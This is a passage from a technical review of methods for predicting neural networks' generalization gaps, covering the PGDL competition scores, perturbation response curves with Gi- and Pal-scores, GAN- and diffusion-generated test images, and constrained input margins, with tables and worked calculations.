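| Task | Augmented in training? | Winner | Blended margins | Augmented margins | Runner-up | Third place | Noise |
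|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10 | no | 0.00 | 1.11 | 5.73 | 52.59 | 6.07 | 0.10 |
| 2: SVHN | no | 32.05 | 47.33 | 44.60 | 20.62 | 6.44 | 5.23 |
| 4: CINIC-10 | no | 31.79 | 43.22 | 47.22 | 57.81 | 15.42 | 1.50 |
| 5: CINIC-10 | no | 15.92 | 34.57 | 22.82 | 24.89 | 10.66 | 1.40 |
| 6: Flowers | half the examples | 43.99 | 11.46 | 8.67 | – | 13.90 | 7.76 |
| 7: Pets | half the examples | 12.59 | 21.98 | 11.97 | – | 7.56 | 8.02 |
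| 8: Fashion-MNIST | no | 9.24 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 13.79 | 16.23 | 0.67 |
| 9: CIFAR-10 | flips and crops | 25.86 | 20.78 | 15.25 | 11.30 | 2.28 | 9.58 |
| **Mean, Tasks 4–5** | | 23.9 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 41.4 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| **Mean, Tasks 6–9** | | 22.9 | 13.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.5 |

By the one-group formula, a score of 22.9 corresponds to about 77% of pairs ordered correctly, and a score of 10 to about 68%. Even the winner scored far below the organisers' oracle, which reached about 60 on the public tasks.

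Almost half of the winner's total over the four final tasks came from Task 6, where it scored 43.99. Without Task 6, its mean drops from 22.9 to 15.9, only slightly ahead of the team's own blended margins at 14.7. Natekar and Sharma ran only their three complete predictors on the final tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether the clustering index or the blended images produced the high Task 6 score.

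Reports of the runner-up's final score differ slightly. Aithal and colleagues give 10.6, while Lassance and colleagues and Mouton give 10.16, so the 10.6 may be missing a digit. The source of the earlier score of 41.8 is also unclear. Aithal and colleagues say it comes from the public tasks, but the per-task scores in the table average 36.6 on Tasks 1 and 2 and 41.4 on Tasks 4 and 5, so it may be a leaderboard score from the development phase.

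### How far the scores fell

The organisers reviewed the competition in *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021). Mouton, citing their analysis, reports that the winning solution's performance fell by 41% on the final tasks and the runner-up's by 76%, and describes this as severe overfitting to the development tasks.

The winner's 41% doesn't match the winning predictor's own scores, but it does match a comparison between two different predictors. This is a calculation from the published scores, not a breakdown given by the organisers:

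- Natekar and Sharma's best mean on Tasks 4 and 5 was 38.9, from blended margins.
- Their best mean on the final tasks was 22.92, from the index times the mixup error.
- 1 − 22.92/38.9 = 0.41, a fall of 41%.

The runner-up's 76% fits the same kind of comparison, from 41.8 to 10.16. Comparing each predictor with itself on Tasks 4 and 5 and on the final tasks gives very different results:

| Predictor | Tasks 4–5 | Final tasks | Change |
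|---|---|---|---|
| Index × mixup error (winner) | 23.9 | 22.9 | −4% |
| Blended margins | 38.9 | 13.9 | −64% |
| Augmented margins | 35.0 | 9.3 | −73% |
| Runner-up's penalties | 41.4 | 10.2 | −75% |

The winning predictor's score barely fell, and if Tasks 1 and 2 are included, its final score was higher than its development mean of 19.9. The 41% therefore overstates the loss for the winning predictor and understates it for the team's margins. The ranking of the predictors did not carry over, as blended margins led the winning product by 15 points on Tasks 4 and 5 but trailed it by 9 on the final tasks.

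The predictor with the best development scores did not get the best final score. If the organisers had allowed only one final submission, Natekar and Sharma would presumably have entered the blended margins, which would still have won, but with a score of 13.9 instead of 22.9. Mouton considers Natekar and Sharma's three final scores the most reliable in the competition because each came from a different measure, whereas the runners-up used their three attempts to try different penalties for the same measure.

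Percentage changes in the CMI score also overstate how much the rankings worsened. By the one-group formula, the share of pairs that the blended margins ranked correctly fell from about 85% to about 72%.

Harder final tasks can't explain the whole pattern, because the noise-resilience entry improved from 1.5 to 6.5. But Task 8 seems to have been hard for almost everyone. Its networks have very similar generalization gaps, and the two margin predictors scored below 2 on it.

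### Networks that had trained on altered images

According to Mouton, the organisers considered predictors that measure robustness to augmentation especially prone to overfitting, because augmentations that work well for one dataset may not suit another and because some of the networks had trained on augmented images.

The runner-up's penalties show the mismatch between augmentations and datasets. Two thirds of the maximum penalty for an image comes from flips. A flip is a fair test on photographs of animals, but it turns some of SVHN's digits into shapes that are not digits, and it hardly changes a symmetrical shirt in Fashion-MNIST. Changing the saturation of Fashion-MNIST's greyscale images does nothing, so the two heaviest penalties on that dataset are for the same alteration. Aithal and colleagues chose the penalties without access to the Fashion-MNIST task.

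Augmented training causes a different problem. Suppose two networks trained without flips have gaps of 15 and 25 points and correctly classify 96% and 90% of their flipped training images, so the flip test ranks them correctly. Suppose retraining both with random flips reduces the gaps to 9 and 14 points. Both networks have now fitted the flipped images too, so both score close to 100% on them, and the test can no longer rank them even though their gaps still differ.

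In a collection such as DEMOGEN, where only some networks were trained with augmentation, the same test could look better than it is, because detecting which networks used augmentation would raise its score.

The scores support this diagnosis only in part. Tasks 1 and 9 both use CIFAR-10, but only the Task 9 networks trained with flips and crops. Consistent with the diagnosis, the runner-up scored 52.59 on Task 1 and 11.30 on Task 9. Flips and crops account for 20 of the 27 penalty points in the runner-up's best version. Natekar and Sharma's augmented margins, which also use flips and zooms, instead scored higher on Task 9 (15.25) than on Task 1 (5.73). One possible reason is that a margin still varies between networks when they classify every flipped image correctly, while a penalty for changed answers doesn't. The two tasks also differ in architecture, number of networks and range of test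 accuracy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation. The low margin scores on Task 8 need another explanation, because its networks trained without augmentation.

Within-class mixup largely avoided this problem in PGDL because the augmentations the organisers described did not include blending. It could have the same problem with networks trained on mixup, which would also have fitted blends of their training images. Natekar and Sharma had warned that anyone using altered images to compare finished networks needs to know which alterations the networks were trained on. Entrants could not check this for the hidden final tasks.

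## Perturbation response curves (2021)

The winners of the PGDL competition blended images of the same class at one strength, half of each image. Schiff and colleagues instead perturb the training images at increasing strengths and plot the network's accuracy against strength. They call the plot a perturbation response curve. The idea is that two networks with the same accuracy on even blends may have lost accuracy at different rates as the strength increased, and that this difference could help predict their generalization gaps.

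### Building the curve

The method works with any trained network and any perturbation whose strength can be adjusted:

1. Choose a perturbation with a strength α, such as the angle of a rotation or the share of a second image in a blend.
2. Choose the layer at which to apply it. Layer 0 is the image itself, and layer 1 is the first hidden representation.
3. Pick evenly spaced strengths between a minimum and a maximum.
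4. At each strength, perturb a random sample of training examples, keep their labels, and record the share that the network still classifies correctly.
5. Integrate the accuracies, which gives a second curve showing the area accumulated up to each strength.

For the PGDL networks, the perturbation was a blend of two training images, (1 − α)*x* + α*x*′. Within a class, α ran from 0 to 0.5, where the blend is farthest from both originals. Between classes, α stayed below 0.5 and the blend took the label of the dominant image, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog was labeled a cat. This avoids the unclear labels that had led Natekar and Sharma to blend only within classes. Schiff and colleagues argue that a network must have separated the classes well if its prediction doesn't change until the blend is almost even.

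They also tried adding normally distributed noise to the images and found that blending predicted the gaps better, although they give no scores for noise. Blending may work better because most random noise changes an image in directions that hardly affect a network's answer.

### The Gi-score and the Pal-score

Ranking networks requires a single number for each curve. For this, Schiff and colleagues borrowed two statistics from the study of income inequality. The Gini coefficient compares the cumulative share of income, counted from the poorest up, with the straight line that equal incomes would produce. The Palma ratio divides the income of a group at the top by that of a group at the bottom.

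Here the straight line belongs to an ideal network that classifies every perturbed image correctly. Its accumulated area at strength α is simply α. With strengths rescaled to run from 0 to 1, let *C*(α) be the accumulated area of a real network. Then

Gi-score = (area between the straight line and *C*) / (area under the straight line)

Pal-score = (area under *C* over the strongest 60% of strengths) / (area under *C* over the weakest 10%)

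The ideal network has a Gi-score of 0 and a Pal-score of 0.42/0.005 = 84. A larger Gi-score or a smaller Pal-score predicts a larger generalization gap.

Suppose network A loses accuracy steadily, following 1 − 0.4α, while network B loses little at first, following 1 − 0.4α³. Both fall to 60% at α = 1.

For network A:

- the accumulated area is α − 0.2α², which lies 0.2α² below the straight line
- the area between them is 0.2/3 = 0.0667, and the area under the line is 0.5
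- the Gi-score is 0.0667/0.5 = 0.133
- the Pal-score is 0.3576/0.00493, or about 72

For network B:

- the accumulated area is α − 0.1α⁴, so the area between the curves is 0.1/5 = 0.02
- the Gi-score is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04
- the Pal-score is 0.4002/0.0050, or about 80

Both scores rank A's gap as larger. A single measurement at the strongest perturbation gives 60% for both networks, so it can't separate them. Schiff and colleagues found real pairs like this in PGDL, where two networks had nearly the same accuracy on even blends but clearly different gaps, and the curve of the network with the larger gap fell faster. They show only a couple of examples, so it's unclear how often this happens.

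Rearranging the integral makes the Gi-score easier to interpret. With *A*(α) as the accuracy at strength α,

Gi-score = 2 × ∫ (1 − α)(1 − *A*(α)) dα, from 0 to 1

For network A this is 0.8 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 0.133, as before. The formula gives an average error rate on perturbed images, with more weight on weak perturbations. One could estimate it without a curve by drawing a random strength for each image, using the same weights as probabilities, and measuring the error rate. This is the vicinal risk of Chapelle and colleagues, with blended images as the neighbourhood of each training example.

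The Gi-score only loosely resembles the Gini coefficient. A network with 60% accuracy at every perturbation strength has a perfectly even curve, so a measure of inequality would be 0, but its Gi-score is 0.4.

The formula also gives zero weight to errors at the maximum strength, which is α = 0.5 for blends within a class. Natekar and Sharma used only that strength, so the Gi-score and their mixup error carry partly different information. This may explain why the two work well together.

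The Pal-score's denominator hardly matters when networks stay accurate under weak perturbations, and it differs by only about 1% between A and B. The published pseudocode also computes a simpler quantity than the definition. It divides the area of one narrow strip of the accuracy curve, 60% of the way along, by the area of another at 10%. This gives about 0.79 for A and 0.91 for B, which ranks them in the same order but on a different scale. Two implementations could therefore report different Pal-scores for the same network.

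### Scores on the PGDL networks

By 2021 the organisers had released all 550 networks, so Schiff and colleagues could score their predictors on all eight tasks. The table gives CMI scores. "Mixup error" is the error on equal blends of examples from the same class, which the winner multiplied by a clustering index. The means over Tasks 1 to 5 and Tasks 6 to 9 are calculated from the scores for each task.

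| Task | Gi, within class | Gi, between classes | Gi, between classes, layer 1 | Mixup error | Gi within class + mixup error | Competition winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.84 | 3.03 | 7.88 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2: SVHN, Network in Network | 41.75 | 26.58 | 12.17 | 22.75 | 38.08 | 32.05 |
| 4: CINIC-10, fully convolutional | 22.97 | 21.01 | 12.58 | 30.30 | 33.76 | 31.79 |
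| 5: CINIC-10, fully convolutional | 11.46 | 6.96 | 8.39 | 19.51 | 20.33 | 15.92 |
| 6: Flowers, Network in Network | 42.44 | 33.05 | 7.52 | 35.30 | 40.06 | 43.99 |
| 7: Pets, Network in Network | 16.21 | 18.46 | 4.68 | 9.99 | 13.19 | 12.59 |
| 8: Fashion-MNIST, VGG-like | 5.10 | 4.48 | 16.16 | 7.75 | 10.30 | 9.24 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 30.54 | 34.34 | 22.59 | 14.18 | 33.16 | 25.86 |
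| **Mean, all tasks** | 21.41 | 18.49 | 11.49 | 17.48 | 23.62 | 21.43 |
| **Mean, Tasks 1–5** | 19.3 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 23.1 | 19.9 |
| **Mean, Tasks 6–9** | 23.6 | 22.6 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 24.2 | 22.9 |

The within-class Gi-score on input images averages 21.41, almost exactly the winner's average, and ranges from 0.84 to 42.44 across tasks. It does not use a clustering index.

Measuring the whole curve instead of its end adds about four points on average, but the gain comes entirely from the four Network in Network tasks, where the within-class Gi-score averages 32.7 and the mixup error 20.6. On the other four tasks, the mixup error does better, averaging 14.4 against 10.1 for the Gi-score. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy at strong perturbations, which the Gi-score counts least, may matter more for the fully convolutional networks.

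Blending fails almost completely on Task 1, however one summarizes the curve. The competition's runner-up scored 52.59 on this task by flipping, cropping and recolouring the same training images. Altered images can therefore help predict the gaps in this task, so the problem seems to be the choice of perturbation.

Blending between classes does somewhat worse on average than blending within a class, although it does better on Tasks 7 and 9. Applying the blend at the first hidden layer lowers most scores, but it raises the Gi-scores on Task 5 by about a point. On the two VGG-like tasks, between-class blending at layer 1 scores higher than either kind of blending at the input. Schiff and colleagues left this pattern for future work, and two tasks are too few to establish a rule. Someone with a new set of networks would have to guess which version to use or check against held-out data.

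The Pal-score did worse on average than the Gi-score in all four matching versions, for instance 18.65 against 21.41 for within-class blends of the input. Schiff and colleagues designed the Pal-score for cases where the middle of the curve is uninformative, but on these networks leaving out the middle seems to have made its predictions worse.

The calculation takes fairly little compute. Each point on a curve used 180 random batches of 128 images, or 23,040 images, a little under half of CIFAR-10's training set. Computing a curve on one V100 graphics processor took well under the competition's target of five minutes per network, although the competition used an older processor. Computing the score from a finished curve takes less than a millisecond. Schiff and colleagues repeated the calculation 20 times with different random samples and found that the CMI score stabilized quickly as the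 number of batches grew.

Oxford Flowers has only 2,040 training images, so a sample of 23,040 would use each one about eleven times, with different partners. The method is just as usable on a small dataset, but the sample contains much less independent information than 23,040 distinct images would.

The scores vary a little from one run to another. *Gi and Pal Scores* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, gives scores for the same eight basic variants. The mean for the within-class Gi-score differs by only 0.1 between the two papers, but individual task scores differ by up to two points. The earlier paper defines the Gi-score as the area between the curves, without the division. That can't explain the differences, because dividing every network's score by the same number doesn't change the ranking. A lead of a point or two on a single task is therefore not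 worth interpreting.

### Combining scores

The best average in the main comparison, 23.62, comes from combining the within-class Gi-score with the mixup error. Schiff and colleagues combined them using principal component analysis, which treats each network as a point whose coordinates are its two scores and finds the direction along which the points spread out most. A network's position along that direction is its combined score.

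This procedure uses no measured generalization gaps, but it needs a group of networks trained on the same data, because a single network has no spread from which to compute a combined score. The result also depends on the scales of the two scores, since the one that varies more dominates the direction. Putting both on the same scale first gives a slightly higher average of 23.83. If the two scores rise together, the procedure then amounts to adding them.

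Another combination, the product of the within-class Pal-scores at layers 0 and 1, can be computed for each network on its own. Its average score is 22.08 over all tasks and 24.7 over Tasks 6 to 9, slightly above the 24.2 of the Gi and mixup combination.

Some of the other combinations are hard to interpret. Averaging the within-class and between-class Pal-scores gave 24.84 on Task 1, where neither score alone exceeded 3.14, but only 1.64 on Task 4. Combining the same two scores by principal components gave 2.36 on Task 1. Two sensible ways of combining the same scores should not give such different results, so the 24.84 is weak evidence that combining them can work on that task.

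### Networks trained to tolerate rotation, shifts and colour changes

In a second experiment, Schiff and colleagues used the curves to measure invariance, the degree to which a network's answers stay the same when an image changes in a particular way. They trained their own VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying depth, batch size, learning rate and, for VGG, batch normalization. They perturbed the images with rotations, horizontal shifts, vertical shifts and colour changes.

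For each perturbation, they trained every configuration three times, once without augmentation, once with random perturbations up to half of the full range, and once with the full range. For shifts, the full range was half the image in either direction. For rotation, it was any angle on CIFAR-10 but only 90 degrees either way on SVHN, because they did not want a network to treat digits at every angle alike. This gave up to 54 ResNets and 144 VGG networks for each dataset and perturbation. They kept only those with at least 80% training accuracy, which left 34 ResNets and 93 VGG networks for rotation on CIFAR-10.

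They then randomly perturbed the test images over the full range and measured each network's gap on them. They compared the Gi-score with two simpler predictors, both computed from perturbed training images: accuracy on 10% of the training set with random perturbations, and the plain average of the accuracies on the curve. The table gives the Gi-score's CMI score, with the better simple predictor's in brackets.

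| Perturbation | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, SVHN | VGG, CIFAR-10 | VGG, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 41.54 (27.99) | 54.11 (48.14) | 15.29 (16.99) | 46.11 (44.05) |
| Horizontal shift | 50.07 (45.03) | 34.56 (29.88) | 34.31 (33.48) | 25.94 (24.28) |
| Vertical shift | 34.85 (26.79) | 59.02 (52.39) | 39.07 (37.33) | 52.83 (52.22) |
| Colour change | 44.63 (39.12) | 50.08 (43.26) | 30.79 (29.37) | 29.45 (30.07) |

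The Gi-score was best in 14 of the 16 settings. Its lead averaged seven points for the ResNets but less than one for the VGG networks.

These scores are higher than most of those on PGDL, but they are for predicting a different quantity, the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on rotated test images. For example, a hypothetical network trained only on upright photographs might have 99% training accuracy, 85% on upright test images and 40% on rotated ones. Its ordinary gap is 14 points, and its gap on rotated images is 59. A second network, trained with full rotation, might reach 95%, 80% and 79%, which gives gaps of 15 and 16 points. The two networks' ordinary gaps are almost equal, but their gaps on rotated images differ by 43 points.

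Nearly all of that difference comes from rotation, and it shows up just as well when the training images are rotated. The experiment therefore tests whether a network's response to perturbed training images carries over to test images perturbed the same way. This is useful to someone who expects rotated images, but it is little help in predicting which network will do better on new upright ones.

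A predictor could also score well by detecting how much augmentation a network was trained with. Schiff and colleagues treated depth, learning rate, batch size and, for VGG, batch normalization as known hyperparameters, but not the amount of augmentation, which distinguishes the three versions of each configuration. Augmented training made perturbation tests harder to interpret in PGDL, but here it lowers both the error on the perturbed training images and the gap.

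The Gi-score's lead over the plain average is puzzling. Both average the same accuracies and differ only in their weights. In PGDL the strengths ran from no perturbation to the strongest, so the Gi-score gave most weight to weak blends. For rotation on SVHN, the strengths run from 90 degrees clockwise, through the upright image, to 90 degrees counter-clockwise. By the formula above, the clockwise end gets a weight of 2, the upright image 1 and the counter-clockwise end 0, so three quarters of the total weight falls on clockwise rotations. Similarly, left shifts count for more than right shifts, and upward shifts for more than downward ones.

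Schiff and colleagues suggest that the Gi-score may capture the varying effects of different amounts of perturbation. But on a two-sided range, its weights depend more on direction than on amount, and there is no obvious reason why clockwise rotations should reveal more than counter-clockwise ones. Recalculating the score from the other end of the range would be a simple check. Schiff and colleagues dropped the Pal-score from this experiment because they considered it suited to curves that fall steadily, and these curves rise and then fall.

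### Choosing a predictor on tasks that are already public

Once the PGDL networks were public, the final tasks were no longer hidden, so anyone could score a predictor on all eight tasks, see the results and try another. Schiff and colleagues included eleven of their own variants in their main comparison. They also scored a larger set of combinations, including 43 from three of their six ways of combining scores. The best of so many variants will tend to score better on these networks than on new ones.

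There is some evidence that this did little harm. Among the eleven variants, the Gi and mixup combination has the highest mean on the four development tasks, at 23.1, so a researcher who had looked only at those tasks would also have picked it and would have scored 24.2 on the final ones. Among the eight basic variants, the within-class Gi-score on input images likewise scores highest on both sets of tasks.

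However, this check covers only the last step. The final tasks may also have influenced the earlier decisions to use blends instead of noise, to stop at α = 0.5 and to try layers 0 and 1. Mouton raises this objection against three papers that used the collection after its release: this one, *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* and *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*. None of them reports the development and final tasks separately or states that either set was held out while its predictor was being developed, so he questions how reliable their scores are.

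When Mouton separated the two sets of tasks, the better of two margin predictors from the optimal transport paper averaged 27.29 on the development tasks and 7.55 on the final ones. The Gi and mixup combination averaged 23.05 and 24.18, respectively. So the curves' good average, unlike that of the margins, did not depend on the development tasks.

Their lead over the competition winner is small, though. The scores on the final tasks are 24.2 and 22.9, which by the one-group formula means ordering about 78% of pairs correctly instead of 77%. Natekar and Sharma earned their score without seeing those tasks. The plain within-class Gi-score is arguably the stronger result, because it matches the winner using only blended images. As with the winner, almost half of its total on the final tasks comes from Oxford Flowers.

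The scores also lack a theoretical basis, as Schiff and colleagues acknowledge. They hoped to work out the conditions under which the scores rank networks correctly. Reading the Gi-score as a vicinal risk partly justifies it, since error on blends should follow error on new images if the blends resemble them, but it doesn't explain the particular weights, which came from economics. In their conference slides, they nevertheless propose the method as a criterion for choosing models, comparable to *R*². Unlike an *R*² of 0.9, a Gi-score of 0.1 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other networks trained on the same data.

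Later papers have tended to copy the published scores. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) compared a new margin predictor with the Gi and mixup combination, using the combination's reported results for each task. They developed their own predictor on Tasks 1 to 5 only and used the same settings for every task, which makes their final scores easier to trust. Their table gives the combination's average over Tasks 6 to 9 as 23.62, but that is its average over all eight tasks. Mouton's later thesis gives the correct figure, 24.18. The error did not change the order of the predictors.

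In *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022) linked a network's units according to how strongly their outputs correlated over the training data, and summarized the shape of the resulting graph in a few numbers. They tested eleven combinations of these numbers, using only Tasks 1 and 2 of the collection. They also fitted linear models to predict the gaps, both from their own numbers and from the competition winners' measures. The fitting requires networks whose gaps are already known, so their comparison with the winners is weak evidence of how either would rank networks on a dataset without held-out data.

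## Perturbations kept close to real images (2021–2024)

A small colour image with randomly chosen pixel values looks like static, as do almost all possible images. Photographs fill a tiny part of image space, so most ways of changing a photograph produce an image outside that part. A network's answers on such images may be a poor guide to its accuracy on new photographs.

Mouton and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from earlier work by David Stutz and others. In MNIST, the pixels along the border are black in every training image. A network can be very sensitive to those pixels and still classify new digits correctly, because their borders are black too. A measure that counts this sensitivity will predict a larger generalization gap than the network has.

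Two main approaches try to avoid unrealistic images. One replaces altered training images with new ones from an image generator. The other still measures the margin, but only along directions in which the training images vary a lot.

### Generated images as a test set

In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, researchers at Princeton University and Microsoft Research used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns random numbers and a class label into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator to make the discriminator's task harder. The method has three steps:

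1. Train a GAN on the same training set as the classifier.
2. Generate at least as many labelled images as the training set contains.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on them, which serves as the estimate of its test accuracy.

The estimated generalization gap is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on generated images. The same generator can be used for every classifier trained on the same data.

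The researchers used a standard GAN design with default settings and tuned nothing for the PGDL networks. The estimated gaps had a CMI score of 62.62 on Task 1, where blending images had failed almost completely. This is close to the score of the organisers' oracle, which was about 60 on the public tasks. The method beat the top three teams' predictors on four of the six tasks the researchers tried. The exceptions were Task 2, where margins on altered images did better, and Task 4, where the runner-up did. Mouton's worry that later papers had tuned their predictors on the public final tasks applies less here, because the settings came from an existing software library. However, the researchers point out that those settings may suit CIFAR-10 and similar datasets especially well.

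On the DEMOGEN networks, the goal is a numerical estimate. The table gives *R*² for the margin regression of Jiang and colleagues and for two ways of using accuracy on generated images. In one, the researchers used networks with known test accuracy to fit a straight line that predicts test accuracy from accuracy on generated images. In the other, they used accuracy on generated images directly as the estimate.

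| Predictor | Nine-layer networks, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin regression | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Generated images, fitted line | 0.995 | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Generated images, no fitting | 0.928 | 0.995 | 0.975 |

The last row matters most to someone without held-out data. Its first two figures may be swapped, because the paper also gives an *R*² of 0.981 for a line fitted to all the CIFAR-10 ResNets, and the best-fitting line should not do worse than no fitting.

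For the CIFAR-100 networks, an *R*² of 0.975 means a typical error of √0.025, or 16%, of the standard deviation of the test accuracies. If these accuracies were spread evenly over their range of roughly 10% to 70%, their standard deviation would be about 17 points and the typical error about 2.7 points. A held-out set of around 300 images would give similar precision. The estimate also worked across architectures. In a mixed pool of VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and other networks, accuracy on generated images had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with test accuracy of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

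The method has no score on Tasks 6 and 7, the flower and pet photographs. The researchers found that GAN training needed too much adjustment on these datasets because the training sets were small and the class sizes uneven. The method therefore failed on the datasets where setting aside images for a test set does the most harm.

### Why imperfect generators can still work

As is well known, GANs often produce only a fraction of the variety in real images, and a discriminator can usually still tell their images from real ones at the end of training. The researchers therefore did not expect accurate estimates, and they know of no theory that fully explains the accuracy they found.

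The generator must not copy its training images, or a classifier would score as well on generated images as on the training set and the estimated gap would be zero. The GAN's objective does not prevent copying, but in earlier experiments cited in the paper, generated images differed from their nearest training images.

The researchers also compared sets of images by their representations just before each classifier's last layer. For each class, they computed a distance between two sets from the means and covariances of the representations, then summed the distances over classes. For all 216 CIFAR-10 ResNets in DEMOGEN, the generated images were closer to the test images than the training images were. For the 162 networks with at least 97% training accuracy, the generated images were also closer to the test images than to the training images, even though the generator was not trained on any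 test images. A likely reason is that a network represents the exact images it has fitted differently from all others, so it represents any new, fairly realistic image much as it represents the test images.

Half of DEMOGEN's CIFAR-100 networks had been trained with random crops and flips. Training the GAN on cropped and flipped images made its estimates clearly wrong for the networks trained without augmentation. The estimates were accurate for both halves when the researchers removed augmentation from GAN training, and best when they applied the same changes to real and generated images.

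A generated image is not strictly a perturbation, because it does not start from a particular training image. The method is closer to vicinal risk, but it uses a learned distribution instead of a small neighborhood around each training example. Mouton finds it hard to call the method a complexity measure because it doesn't link generalization to any property of the network. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the estimate, but a good score on generated images does not help explain why one network generalizes better than another.

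### How accurate newer generators would be

Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image step by step, and related methods have since become common alternatives to GANs. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) studied whether adding generated images to the training set improves a classifier. They did not study whether generated images can replace a test set, but they did measure how far a classifier's error on generated images can be from its error on real test images.

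They trained each generator only on the classifier's own training data. For each generator, they recorded the largest difference between the two errors across 36 classifiers, which the table gives in percentage points. A variational autoencoder is an older kind of generator that makes blurrier images. DermaMNIST and BloodMNIST are sets of medical images.

| Dataset | Variational autoencoder | Diffusion (DDPM) | Score-based diffusion | Flow matching |
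|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12 | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| DermaMNIST | 40 | 40 | 23 | 21 |
| BloodMNIST | 12 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With the best generator for CIFAR-10, the estimate would have been off by at most three points for any of the 36 classifiers. With the best generator for DermaMNIST, it would have been off by 21 points for at least one classifier. These are worst cases, and 32 of the 36 classifiers had trained partly on that generator's images, which probably makes the errors larger than they would be for classifiers trained only on real data. DermaMNIST is also unusual because two thirds of its real images belong to one class, while Kua and Song generated equal numbers of images for each class.

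The estimates get worse when the generator has less training data. When Kua and Song trained the score-based model on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the largest error in its estimates rose from 3 to 13 points. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 8 to 31 points. Small datasets therefore remain a problem even with better generators.

Kua and Song also give a guarantee that any classifier's error rates on real and generated images differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance were 0.05, a classifier with 80% accuracy on generated images would have between 75% and 85% on real ones. But nobody can compute the distance for images, and it would be close to 1 for a GAN that produces only a small part of the variety in real images, so the guarantee cannot explain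 why GANs worked on PGDL.

### Why ordinary input margins fail

Margins measured on the input image predict generalization badly. Mouton and colleagues averaged the input margins over up to 5,000 training images per network and ranked the PGDL networks by the result. The average τ with test accuracy was only 0.24, and τ was negative on Tasks 6 and 8. Input margins do have clear advantages over hidden-layer margins. They need no rescaling, because all networks in a task share the same input space, and they don't require choosing a layer.

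The margin was a worse predictor when it was measured more accurately. The margin formula assumes that class scores change linearly, which might have caused the earlier result, but the average τ fell to 0.09 with an iterative search that follows the curved boundary more closely.

The direction of the change explains this better. Ordinary margins measure the distance to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to flip the network's answer. Mouton shows that, for a CIFAR-10 network that generalized well, the boundary points look identical to the original photographs. Almost every training image has such a boundary nearby, but new photographs are unlikely to differ from the training images in exactly these directions.

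### Constrained margins

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel kept the margin but restricted the search. They took directions from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They allowed an image to move only along the first few of these components. The margin formula then becomes

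constrained margin ≈ (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)) / ‖[∇*f*ᵢ(*x*) − ∇*f*ⱼ(*x*)] *P*ᵀ‖

The numerator is still the true class's lead over a rival. *P* is a matrix with one row per allowed component, and multiplying the gradient difference by its transpose keeps only the part that lies along those components. This part is never longer than the full difference, so by this formula a constrained margin is never smaller than the ordinary one.

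Take the earlier two-input network, where "cat" led "dog" by 2 and the gradients differed by (3, 4). Suppose that the training images vary only in the first input, so the only component is (1, 0), and compare it with a second network whose gradients differ by (1, 10):

- for the first network, the ordinary margin is 2/5 = 0.4 and the constrained margin is 2/3 = 0.67
- for the second network, the ordinary margin is 2/√101 = 0.2 and the constrained margin is 2/1 = 2

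The second network looks more fragile by its ordinary margin, but nearly all its sensitivity is to an input that never changes, like a border pixel in MNIST. By the constrained margin, it looks less fragile than the first.

For the final predictor, Mouton and colleagues used an iterative search, adapted from an algorithm for finding adversarial examples called DeepFool:

1. Use the formula to estimate the distance to the boundary with each rival class.
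2. Move a quarter of the way to the nearest boundary, using only the allowed components.
3. Clip every pixel value to the range found in the dataset, so that the point remains a possible image.
4. Repeat until the distance from the original image changes by less than 0.01, the two scores stop getting closer, or 100 rounds have passed.

The predictor is the average distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, and a larger average predicts a smaller gap. Computing it took one to two minutes per network on a recent graphics processor, and 500 to 1,000 images would probably have been enough for most tasks.

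The number of components must be chosen from the training data alone. Mouton and colleagues plotted the variance along each component, from largest to smallest, on a logarithmic scale and used an automatic method to find the bend in the curve. This gave three components for SVHN and Oxford Pets, four for Fashion-MNIST, five for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and eight for Oxford Flowers. They chose this rule after studying the development tasks, where it came close to the best number on Tasks 1, 2 and 4.

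Searching iteratively instead of using the formula once raised the average CMI score over all tasks from 17.58 to 28.15. The search made a large difference here, unlike for ordinary margins, because constrained boundaries are farther away and the straight-line approximation is reliable only close to the image.

### Scores on each task

The table compares constrained margins with other margins by Kendall's τ, and with other predictors by CMI score. The τ columns measure rank correlation with test accuracy, so a positive value means networks with larger margins tended to be more accurate. "Hidden" is the average margin at the first hidden layer, the best of the layer choices that Mouton and colleagues tried.

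| Task | τ, constrained | τ, ordinary input | τ, hidden | CMI, constrained | CMI, competition winner | CMI, Gi-score + mixup error | CMI, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 39.37 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 62.62 |
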